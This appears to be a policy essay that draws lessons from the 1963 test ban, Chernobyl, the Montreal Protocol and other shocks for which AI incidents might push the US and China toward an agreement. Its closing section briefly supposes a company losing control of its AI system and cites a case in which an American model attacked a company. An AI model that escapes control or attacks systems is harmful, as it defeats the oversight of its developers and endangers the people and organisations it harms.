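Averell Harriman of the United States and Lord Hailsham of Britain began talks in Moscow on 15 July. They first raised a full test ban, but Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and compared Western promises not to spy to a cat's promise not to eat the bacon. Carl Kaysen, a member of Harriman's team, recalled that the Americans telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, who were the experts on underground tests, and nobody answered.

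The rest took ten days. Harriman and Hailsham put off the non-aggression pact, which threatened to divide NATO over Germany, by saying they had to consult their allies. The hardest argument was over the right to withdraw. The White House needed a withdrawal clause to satisfy the Senate and, with China in mind, wanted it to mention nuclear explosions by other countries. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, objected. The negotiators agreed that a country could leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject put its supreme interests at risk. The foreign ministers of the three countries signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963.

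### How Kennedy won the Senate

Kennedy told aides that getting the treaty through the Senate would be "almost in the nature of a miracle", according to *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, a Cambridge thesis on the ratification campaign. His worst problem was the Joint Chiefs, whose opposition in Senate hearings would have doomed the treaty, Burr and Montford think. The Chiefs' chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, was still questioning even an atmospheric ban on 9 July, when Kennedy told him the matter was settled.

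On 12 August the Chiefs gave their approval, with four conditions that became known as the safeguards:

- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests
- continued support for the weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests at short notice
- better equipment for detecting foreign tests

Kaysen later said the Chiefs had charged a "high price". Staying ready for atmospheric tests alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by 1993, when Congress ended the programme. The safeguards also kept the laboratories testing underground, so the treaty did little to slow weapons development.

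The Chiefs had their own reasons to accept the treaty, which they thought would worsen the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing and help stabilise international politics. McNamara had advised Kennedy in 1962 that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. A senator could therefore vote for this treaty without trusting Khrushchev much.

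Late in August the Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 16 votes to 1. Time warned that the vote was less decisive than it looked, because several of the 16 had reserved the right to change their minds. As the full Senate began its debate on 9 September, a subcommittee on military preparedness published a report, approved 6 to 1, in which it predicted "serious and perhaps formidable military disadvantages". The treaty's opponents included two senior members of Kennedy's party, Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and John Stennis, who chaired the subcommittee.

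Kennedy's most useful ally was Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, who met the president that day with the Democratic leader, Mike Mansfield, and then announced that he would vote yes. At the meeting, Kennedy agreed to send the Senate a letter describing the nuclear work that would continue under the treaty. The letter gave senators who feared a Soviet advantage a written assurance they could show their voters. The Press' *Test-Ban Treaty* (1963) reported that Dirksen said it would be "extremely helpful" in calming them.

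On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, with 66 needed. Eight Republicans voted no, according to the Fascinating Politics blog post *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, so 25 of the party's 33 senators voted yes. The Democrats held 67 seats, enough to approve the treaty on their own, but 11 of them, including nine Southerners, voted no. With 55 Democrats voting yes, the treaty would have fallen 11 votes short without Republican support.

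Activists, including Cousins, also helped by organising a citizens' committee to campaign for the treaty, with the White House's encouragement. Opponents wrote to senators in large numbers, but their letters peaked late. Most of the senators and staff interviewed the next spring said they had believed the mail was artificially stimulated and had paid it little attention.

### What Americans thought before and after October 1962

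In Smith's collection of Gallup polls, attention and approval jumped, but both had fallen back before the Senate voted. If the missile crisis had frightened the public into demanding a treaty, the polls should instead show fear and support for a ban rising together in late 1962.

| Measure, in percent | Before the crisis | Soon after | Summer and autumn 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Kennedy's performance | 61 (October 1962) | 76 (December 1962) | 56 (September) |
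| Think a peaceful settlement with Russia is possible | 53 (January 1962) | 61 (December 1962) | 44 (August) |
| Expect a world war within five years | 53 (September 1961) | 24 (April 1963) | no poll |
| Answers naming Cuba as the country's main problem | 2 (August 1962) | 31 (November 1962) | 3 (September) |

Fear of war was probably highest in the last week of October 1962, but there was no national poll on it that week. By April 1963 expectations of war were among the lowest of the 1950s and 1960s. Gallup had last asked the question in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, so part of the decline may have come before the missile crisis. In a study of two Illinois communities during and just after the missile crisis, 65 percent of people said the atomic bomb or fallout had been on their minds, compared with 27 percent that spring. Yet 45 percent thought the crisis had made war less likely,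 while 28 percent thought it had made war more likely.

Americans' hope of a settlement with Moscow also faded. It had risen in December 1962, though some of the rise may have come from a slight change in Gallup's question, from differences with Russia to differences between Russia and the West. By August 1963, two weeks after the treaty was signed, fewer Americans thought a settlement possible than in January 1962. Kennedy's approval was back to 61 percent in June, the same as just before he revealed the missiles, so he took the treaty to the Senate without the extra popularity the crisis had given him.

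Americans supported the treaty, but their support for a test ban agreement predated the crisis. In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) examined 42 national polls on testing and found that opinion had been fairly stable. Most polls asked either whether the United States should stop testing on its own, which the public strongly opposed, or whether it should make an agreement with the Soviet Union, which had solid support. Graham thinks many historians were wrong to treat opinion on testing as a single, changeable attitude that Kennedy's leadership turned around after Cuba.

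A Harris poll published on 8 July 1963, a week before the Moscow talks, found 73 percent of Americans for a test-ban agreement and 17 percent against (Harris 1963, *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*). The 73 percent included 26 points of conditional support, mostly from people who wanted inspections or wanted to be sure that Russia would keep its word. But 82 percent also approved of Kennedy's decision to resume American tests after the Soviet Union resumed its own. The unconditional supporters' reasons reflected fears of both war and fallout. Ending the risk of atomic war accounted for 11 points, stopping "world suicide" for 6, and cutting fallout for 10. None of the reasons Harris listed mentioned Cuba.

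Graham argues that public support between 70 and 79 percent deters politicians from challenging a decision, and cites the ratification as an example. That may be too strong, because 19 senators voted no and Kennedy still had to make concessions to win the Joint Chiefs' support. The public was also less engaged than 73 percent support suggests. In a Survey Research Center poll, 47 percent of women and 22 percent of men had no opinion on the treaty or had not heard of it.

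Graham adds that Kennedy learned how popular a negotiated ban was only after he had decided to seek a limited one. If that is right, public support helped him in the Senate more than it guided him in the negotiations. Graham thinks activists had hidden the ban's popularity by campaigning about fallout and for a moratorium, which the public liked much less than a treaty both sides would sign.

### Did the crisis cause the treaty?

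The case that the crisis helped bring about the test ban rests partly on timing and partly on its effect on Kennedy. Khrushchev made his first concession on inspections within two months of the crisis. Waging Nonviolence (2013) argues that having to resist his own generals as well as Khrushchev changed Kennedy and led to his peace initiatives. Duck of Minerva holds that the crisis made a treaty "possible, even necessary", but gives much of the credit to newly independent countries and to protesters. Leaders may well have stayed frightened after the public calmed down, because they knew more about how close war had come, and polls of ordinary Americans would not show this.

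But Washington had been willing to sign a test ban before the crisis. Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban in 1959, Kennedy and Macmillan had proposed one without inspectors in 1961, and their draft of August 1962 covered the same three environments as the final treaty. *John F. Kennedy and the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (Wenger and Gerber 1999) describes Kennedy as pursuing a ban from his first days in office. *How JFK Moved the World Towards Peace* (Sachs) also credits him for the treaty, and the June speech clearly improved relations. But Kennedy had been just as committed in 1961 and 1962, when the talks failed, so his commitment alone can't explain the timing.

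Khrushchev's answer changed between August 1962 and July 1963, so the best way to test whether the crisis led to the ban is to ask why. He rejected a limited ban out of hand until the late spring of 1963. If fear had been the main reason he changed his mind, he would presumably have accepted the existing draft that winter, when the memory of the danger was freshest.

China fits the timing better. Chinese leaders were planning their own nuclear tests and had publicly accused Khrushchev of giving in over Cuba. In July 1963 a Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow for bitter talks with the Soviet leadership, at about the same time as Harriman. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China as the country that refused to cooperate. At a reception, Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would let Moscow "call [Beijing] to account"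 when China tested a bomb.

Kennedy also worried about a Chinese bomb. He told reporters in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not respond to the hints and argued that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb. He probably wanted to embarrass Beijing more than he expected to stop its programme, and a limited treaty was enough to embarrass it.

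The crisis and the quarrel with China partly overlap as explanations for the treaty. The Chinese attacked Khrushchev for retreating from Cuba, and their attacks gave him a reason to show that dealing with Washington brought results. The crisis may therefore have led to the treaty partly through a dispute inside the communist bloc that no American had planned.

Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that the treaty mattered because West Germany would sign it and so accept that it would not build nuclear weapons, which was one of Moscow's main concerns in Europe. Soviet diplomats did raise this fear repeatedly, along with an American plan for a NATO nuclear force that would include the Germans. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, was bitter that Washington had not consulted him. But Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact and a German peace treaty, and he agreed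 to the test ban without getting either. Mastny asks in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty* (2008) whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente, the easing of Cold War tension. The question is reasonable, because Harriman and Hailsham showed little interest in the rest of Khrushchev's agenda.

Fallout explains why both governments cared about testing, and it influenced the kind of treaty they signed. Hamblin argues that they responded to the political trouble fallout caused and paid little attention to the scientific evidence of harm. The record number of tests in 1962 supports him. Those tests may also have made a ban easier to accept, because each side had just done the atmospheric tests it most wanted. Graham finds that fallout had a limited influence on American opinion, but it could still matter to the government because Eisenhower and Kennedy worried at least as much about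 opinion abroad. When American officials discussed whether to stop or resume testing, they repeatedly raised the reaction in Japan, India and the United Nations.

Without the missile crisis there would probably have been no hotline in June 1963, and perhaps no treaty that summer. An agreement to stop atmospheric tests at some point in the 1960s still seems likely, given the pressure over fallout, the American offers already on the table and Khrushchev's quarrel with Beijing. If so, the crisis sped up a deal that was already close. The documents are not conclusive, and a historian who gives more weight to Khrushchev's private fear of war could reasonably disagree.

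The Cuban missile crisis did not produce the ban on all nuclear tests that Kennedy had worked toward, because it did not resolve the dispute over inspections. Khrushchev had seen how dangerous his rivalry with Washington was, but he still would not let foreign inspectors into his country. The 1963 treaty succeeded because neither side needed inspectors to detect a test in the open air. Inspectors would have to check a cap on the computing power used to train AI models, so it is more like a ban on underground tests.

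## Other shocks that led to agreements, to domestic rules or to a faster race

People cite the test ban because a treaty followed, but seven other shocks had more varied results. The United States joined binding agreements after the Chernobyl reactor accident and the discovery of the ozone hole, and some historians think a war scare in 1983 led to a third. The accident at Three Mile Island changed only American rules. Sputnik sped up the arms race, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped an arms treaty that the Senate was already considering. After COVID-19, most governments adopted a pandemic agreement, but the United States stayed out.

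### Chernobyl: two conventions in five months

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material across Europe. Soviet officials did not admit the accident for nearly three days, by which time workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. The accident killed 31 plant workers and firefighters in the first few months and forced about 116,000 people from their homes. West European governments put their losses, mostly from contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

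President Reagan blamed Moscow for its handling of the Chernobyl accident and backed a treaty with it in the same week. At a summit in Tokyo, he and the leaders of six other industrial democracies declared on 5 May that the Soviet Union had failed in its duty to provide information, and urged governments to draw up a convention on reporting nuclear accidents "with the least possible delay" (Reagan Library, 1986). The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Reagan accused the Soviets of a cover-up, while other leaders at the summit were reluctant to make the accident an East–West issue.

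Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, responded to the Chernobyl accident on 14 May with two proposals. He called for more international work on reactor safety, and the White House said in a statement that his suggestions deserved "the most serious consideration" (Reagan Library, 1986). He also extended a Soviet halt to nuclear testing and invited Reagan to agree on a test ban, but Reagan refused. Both proposals came from the same rival after the same accident, but reporting accidents would have required almost nothing new of the United States, which already accepted that duty, while a test ban would have interfered with its weapons programme.

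Diplomats then worked fast. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body affiliated with the United Nations, already had members from both Cold War blocs. Its board decided on 21 May to call a meeting of experts, who came from 62 countries and drafted two conventions in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). One convention covered early warning of accidents and the other emergency help. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September, and the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed them at once.

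They could move quickly because they already had guidelines to work from. The Tokyo leaders had asked for a convention based on the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which Soviet officials had helped draft. The foreword traces the work back to an expert meeting in June 1982. But nobody had been in a hurry to make the guidelines binding before the accident, so the case that Chernobyl caused the conventions is strong.

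The sceptic's better argument is that the conventions changed little. A country has to report an accident only if it judges that the radiation could cross a border and matter to another country's safety. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, said officials had been slow to report Chernobyl because they had not realised the contamination would leave the country. If that was true, the convention would not have required them to report it sooner. The Netherlands wanted countries to report any accident that needed an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference left that idea for the agency's board to discuss later. The duty to help was weaker still. The agency's draft would have required countries to use their "best endeavours" to help, but the final text required them only to decide promptly whether they would.

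Hans Blix, the agency's director general, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). He also wanted to consider binding minimum standards for reactor safety, but Washington was reluctant. The GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a 1988 report by Congress's audit office, says American officials feared such rules would settle at the "lowest common denominator". The United States ratified the early-warning convention that September, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1997). Although the convention was legally a treaty, its content was closer to that of an alert line.

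### The ozone hole: a treaty before the proof

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. In May 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone levels over Antarctica were about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cutting CFCs by half in stages.

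Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, did not think the ozone hole had caused the treaty, although the order of events suggests that it did. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he told a Senate committee that most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly during the talks. No model had predicted it, it might have had a natural cause, and thirty years of measurements had shown no meaningful ozone loss over the regions where most people live. Proof that CFCs were responsible came only after the signing. Benedick therefore described the treaty as preventive action against a danger that was still theoretical.

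Governments had also started work on CFCs before the discovery. In March 1985, two months before the British paper, 28 countries met in Vienna and agreed to share information about the chemicals. Their agreement authorized the UN Environment Programme to start talks on controls, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*.

Benedick may have underrated the ozone hole's influence. He had told his delegation never to exaggerate the science, so he had reason to remember the treaty as built on careful evidence. The hole could also have influenced people outside the talks, because NASA's images of it circulated widely between 1985 and 1987. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a prompt automatic cut of at least half, according to a State Department memo in the National Security Archive. The senators did not wait for proof, though they might have voted that way without the images.

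The Montreal Protocol nearly failed in Reagan's cabinet. In early 1987, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several other departments reopened the scientific questions and opposed cutting CFCs by more than 20 percent. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted a 50 percent cut. In May the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical of regulation, estimated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits worth roughly 100 times the costs, and that a further 30 percent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths. The National Security Archive (2024) calls this study a "major break" in the dispute.

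On 18 June Reagan heard both sides and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the environmental agency supported. Historians cannot fully explain how he reached his decision in those six days. Benedick credited private lobbying by George Shultz, the secretary of state. Conservatives in the administration were also weak that month, because Congress was holding daily hearings on the Iran–Contra affair, which involved the administration's secret arms sales to Iran.

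American companies had their own reasons to accept a treaty. A pending court case could have forced the government to cut CFCs at home, and bills in both houses of Congress proposed cuts of up to 95 percent whatever other countries did. A treaty would also limit European and Japanese competitors. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 companies, accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before formal talks began. It did so before it had adequate substitutes. Benedick recalled that the treaty's targets were beyond the best available technology and that the race for replacements started after the signing. As late as March 1988, the chairman of DuPont, a leading producer, refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. He changed course within weeks, after scientists announced ozone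 losses over the Northern Hemisphere.

The negotiators also found a way to act without settling the science. The American plan for the April 1987 talks, the U.S. State Department's *Paper Prepared in the National Security Council*, began with an automatic freeze and a 20 percent cut. Later cuts, of up to 50 and then up to 95 percent, were "subject to science", so someone who doubted the theory could accept the first steps without committing to the later ones. Reagan went further than the plan and made the 50 percent cut automatic. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in March 1988.

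The Soviet Union at first opposed strong controls on CFCs, as Japan and the European Community did, but Americans could not blame the ozone hole on the Soviets because US companies made CFCs too.

### The 1983 war scare and the INF Treaty

The case closest to the missile crisis is also the hardest to judge. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, reported that Moscow feared the exercise might hide a real attack, but hardly anyone outside the two governments knew about this.

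Four years later Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Did the scare lead Reagan toward the treaty?

Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Able Archer helped turn Reagan toward dialogue with Moscow. She pointed out that he began calling for dialogue in a speech on 16 January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. Reagan's diary and memoirs support her. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to reassure them, and in his memoirs he recalled his surprise that many Soviet leaders were afraid of America. A secret review for the White House in 1990 concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Fischer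 also gave weight to *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that left Reagan depressed, so even in her account Able Archer was one influence among several.

Others doubt the scare or its effect. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), found little evidence in Eastern bloc archives that Soviet leaders expected an attack that November. Jack Matlock, who advised Reagan on Soviet affairs and worked on the January speech, held that Reagan had always meant to negotiate once his arms build-up had strengthened his position. Reagan had proposed the treaty's central idea, eliminating these missiles, in November 1981, before the scare.

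The order of events after the scare also fits poorly with Fischer's argument. Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks on 23 November 1983, less than two weeks after Able Archer ended, because new American missiles were arriving in West Germany. They did not return to arms talks until 1985. The breakthrough came in February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that Reagan first limit his missile defence programme. Gorbachev also agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States and to let American inspectors visit Soviet sites, which Khrushchev had refused to do in 1963.

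The scare probably made Reagan readier to talk, but it explains little about the treaty's timing or terms. It is also no evidence of how voters react to a scare, because they did not know about it. A secret scare can affect a president directly, without public alarm, and the missile crisis may have affected Kennedy in the same way. Reagan's reputation as a hawk then helped him in the Senate, which approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

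### Three Mile Island: a problem Americans could fix alone

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure and operator errors partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, whose report led to changes in operator training, emergency planning and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares them. Foreign governments asked for the American reports, and several changed their own training. No treaty followed. The IAEA already existed and the cause of the accident was clear, but no harm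 had crossed a border and the accident had not exposed a gap in international law.

Even at home, the accident was not the only reason reactor construction stalled. Utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

Three Mile Island did influence the response to Chernobyl. Plant operators from East and West founded a worldwide association that copied the American institute's inspections. Three Mile Island may also have contributed to the IAEA's work on reporting guidelines, which began three years later.

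### Sputnik and Afghanistan: when the rival is the shock

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but a rocket that could put a satellite in orbit could probably carry a warhead to the United States. The Eisenhower administration tried to play down the launch, and an admiral called the satellite "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, held hearings on why the country had fallen behind, and his view of the launch prevailed over the administration's. Within a year Congress had created NASA, the civilian space agency, and passed the National Defense Education Act. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, had tripled.

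These ambitions predated Sputnik. The Atlas long-range missile had been a top priority since 1955, and scientists had been asking for more research money since the war. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had wanted $33.5 million for what became the National Science Foundation, but Congress gave it $3.5 million for its first full year. Sputnik fits Kingdon's argument that solutions exist before the problems they get attached to. In 1957 most of the proposals already circulating in Washington were for missiles, laboratories and schools, and hardly anyone had a proposal for limiting rockets.

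Sputnik also strengthened the people who would later argue for limits. In November 1957 Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser and brought a committee of scientists into the White House. Bethe's panel on a test ban followed within months, and the scientists kept their access to the president after the panic over Sputnik had faded.

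The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979 set back arms limits. In June, Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had signed SALT II, a treaty that capped each country's long-range missiles and bombers. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee backed it in November by only 9 votes to 6. On 3 January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate, and it never voted on the treaty.

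The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had nothing to do with missile limits, and Carter still thought the SALT II treaty served the national interest. But the invasion changed what Americans believed about Soviet intentions, and Carter said it had changed his own opinion more than anything else the Soviets had done. He also cut grain sales, led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics and asked for more defence spending.

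SALT II might well have fallen short of 67 votes even without the invasion. Opponents had spent the autumn focusing on a Soviet brigade in Cuba, militants in Tehran had taken American diplomats hostage in November, and in December the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a report against the treaty, with no member voting in the treaty's favour. If the treaty was going to fail, the invasion gave Carter a way to avoid a defeat. Both governments said they would keep to its main limits, and mostly did until Reagan gave them up in 1986. The invasion, or the opposition that preceded it, therefore did more to keep the treaty from gaining legal force than to set off an immediate build-up beyond its limits.

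### COVID-19: an agreement without the United States

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans and spread worldwide. The World Health Organization (WHO) already existed, and its members had strengthened their rules on reporting disease after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Judged by those conditions, the pandemic was more likely than Chernobyl to lead to an agreement.

Americans did not treat Covid-19 as a danger they shared with China. The first known cases were in Wuhan, Chinese officials had withheld information, and nobody could settle whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory. Trump praised Xi's handling of the outbreak in January 2020 but was calling it the "Chinese virus" by March. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 60 percent in 2019 to 73 percent in mid-2020, according to Pew Research Center surveys. That July, Trump gave notice that the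 United States would leave the WHO, which he accused of deferring to Beijing.

President Biden reversed the withdrawal, and in December 2021 the WHO's members agreed to negotiate a pandemic agreement. The talks took more than three years. The hardest dispute was over how countries that share samples of a new virus would get access to the vaccines that companies make from them. Drug companies wanted to protect their patents, and poorer countries remembered that rich ones had bought up the early vaccines. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators, enough to block a treaty, urged Biden not to back the agreement. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States out of the WHO again and ended its part in the talks. The other members adopted the agreement that May, with China in favour, and left the rules on sharing samples and vaccines to a later annex.

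Trump's return may explain the American absence better than anything about the pandemic does. Had he lost the 2024 election, American negotiators would probably have stayed to the end. The opposition of 49 senators suggests that the result would still have been something less than a treaty. By then the parties disagreed about the pandemic, and many Republicans saw the WHO as part of what had gone wrong.

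### The seven cases by condition

The table sets out the conditions as they stood when governments had to choose. Several entries are judgment calls.

| Shock and result | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Existing institution | Ready text | Industry consent | Rival's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986: two conventions | Yes | Yes | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the guidelines | Little sign of opposition | Had the accident |
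| Ozone hole, 1985: Montreal Protocol | Not until after signing | Expected worldwide | Yes, the UN Environment Programme | Partly, the Vienna agreement | Yes in the US, no in Europe | None in particular |
| War scare, 1983: INF Treaty, link disputed | Disputed | Threatened, none occurred | Talks, which then collapsed | Yes, Reagan's 1981 offer | Not a factor | Feared an attack |
| Three Mile Island, 1979: domestic rules | Yes | No | Yes, the IAEA | No | Yes, to domestic reform | None |
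| Sputnik, 1957: faster race | Yes | No | None for space | No | Companies gained from the race | Launched it |
| Afghanistan, 1979: SALT II shelved | Yes | Yes, but unrelated to the treaty | Yes, regular arms talks | Yes, a signed treaty | Not a factor | Invaded |
| COVID-19, 2020: agreement without the US | Disputed | Yes | Yes, the WHO | Partly, the WHO's existing rules | Contested | First known outbreak |

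No single condition distinguishes the shocks that led to agreements from the others. SALT II had a clear cause, working negotiators and a finished text, and Carter still had to put it aside. COVID-19 harmed more countries than Chernobyl did. Countries agreed to the ozone treaty before anyone had proved what was causing the ozone loss.

Blaming the rival did not always prevent a deal either. The Soviet Union was responsible for both Chernobyl and the invasion of Afghanistan, but Americans blamed the accident on secrecy and incompetence and saw the invasion as aggression. Asking a careless government to promise better behavior is easier than trusting a hostile one.

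Each agreement the United States joined also required little of Washington or was close to what it already wanted, a pattern the table does not list. The accident-reporting agreement required what American officials believed they already did, the ozone treaty kept American companies from facing cuts alone, and the INF Treaty was Reagan's own offer. The 1963 test ban still allowed underground testing. This pattern may matter more than any of the six conditions, but it is also the easiest to find in hindsight, since governments rarely sign treaties they think are bad for them.

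### What a hand-picked set can show

Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, so seven cases are too few to show which condition mattered. The cases do support two modest claims. Chernobyl shows that a binding agreement can follow a shock within five months, even when the rival caused the shock. Afghanistan shows that a finished treaty and a working channel are not enough.

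The cases cannot show how often shocks lead to agreements, because shocks followed by nothing are easy to miss. Historians write about the ozone hole partly because a treaty followed, but far fewer people remember 9 November 1979, when a training tape made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack. That false alarm led to no agreement with Moscow. Earlier that year, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat, and the treaty that bans biological weapons still has no inspectors. The Fukushima reactor accident of 2011 got the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members responded with a non-binding action plan. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to calls for a new international agreement, but governments did not begin to negotiate one until COVID-19.

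Such omissions could change the rate considerably. Three of the seven shocks, or 43 percent, preceded an agreement that the United States joined, or two of seven if the war scare does not count. If the list omitted 30 comparable shocks that led to no agreement, the true rate would be 3 in 37, or about 8 percent. Thirty is an invented number, and nobody has made a full list.

A hand-picked set of cases can also leave out successes. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off England and spilled its oil, and two years later governments adopted conventions on oil pollution. Countries have also reached agreements without a disaster. Twelve of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, before anyone had fought over the continent, and the Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967, before anyone had put a weapon in orbit.

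The seven cases also provide fewer than seven independent tests, because four belong to the same Cold War rivalry and Three Mile Island changed the response to Chernobyl.

Finally, anyone who fills in a table like this one already knows how each case ended. The Vienna agreement of 1985 contained no limits on CFCs, but it counts as a partly ready text because the Montreal Protocol grew out of it. If the Montreal talks had failed, the same agreement would look like evidence that governments were willing only to share information about CFCs.

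## Which kinds of AI incident would favour a deal with China

The kind of incident matters at least as much as its size. A disaster that kills thousands could make a deal with Beijing less likely if Americans blame China for it, while an accident that kills nobody could help if both governments think it might have happened to them. The most important questions are whom Americans blame, whether the obvious remedy requires China's cooperation, and whether the incident weakens or strengthens the argument for racing China. The table gives the most likely answers for six kinds of incident. These are judgments, and one incident can fit two rows, for example if terrorists used a Chinese model.

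| Incident | Who gets the blame | Obvious remedy | Does it need China? | Race argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American company loses control of its system | The company, and perhaps officials who left it alone | Tests, incident reports, an off switch | Not at first | Weaker |
| A Chinese company loses control of its system | The company and the Chinese government | Chinese safeguards and prompt warnings | Yes | Weaker if it looks like an accident, stronger if it looks like an attack |
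| Terrorists use AI to kill many people | The terrorists, then whoever supplied the model | Keeping dangerous models and materials from such groups | Yes | Little changed |
| China makes a sudden leap in capability | American officials who let it happen | More money, fewer rules, tighter chip controls | No | Much stronger |
| Military AI nearly causes a clash | The other side, then the machines | Human control and contact between commanders | Yes | Stronger in public, perhaps weaker among leaders |
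| Experts, tests or resigning staff give warning, and nobody is hurt | Nobody in particular | Whatever the person giving the warning proposes | Depends on the proposal | Little changed |

### When a company loses control of its system

An accident at an American company would weaken the argument that the US must race China on AI, but Washington could apply the most obvious remedies alone, as it did after Three Mile Island.

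Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The scripts proposed six measures, none of which needs Beijing's consent: federal tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, an off switch, tighter export controls on chips, state safety laws if Congress did nothing, and more local say over data centres. In the first round, people supported all six whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The off switch is especially popular. In a June 2026 poll for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed one.

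Domestic rules could still lead to a deal indirectly. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same, and most of these men saw that as a reason to support a binding international agreement. American makers of CFCs reasoned similarly in 1986, when they faced cuts at home that their foreign competitors might escape. This is probably the most realistic route from an American accident to an agreement with China, but it is slow, because Washington would have to restrict its own companies first.

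A deal could come sooner if an American AI system did damage in China as well as in the United States. China would then have its own reason to want limits on American labs, though the United States would first have to convince it that the damage was not an attack.

Responding to an accident at a Chinese company would require China's cooperation from the start. Americans might find it hard to trust China's account, because a government that had launched a cyberattack would also call it an accident. If they believed it was an accident, they might blame secrecy and carelessness, as they did after Chernobyl, and ask for a duty to give warning of such accidents. American companies would probably conclude that their own systems are safer and should therefore stay ahead, which adds a safety claim to the existing argument for racing China.

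Beijing is unlikely to sign an agreement that binds only China, so the best fit for this case is a mutual duty to report accidents. Reporting would be a small burden on each side, and either might be the next to need the other's reports.

It may also be hard to tie an incident to one country. Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download, so a "Chinese" system could be running on an American server under an American's instructions. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model attacked an American company in the Hugging Face case, and a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence.

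### Terrorists and near-clashes

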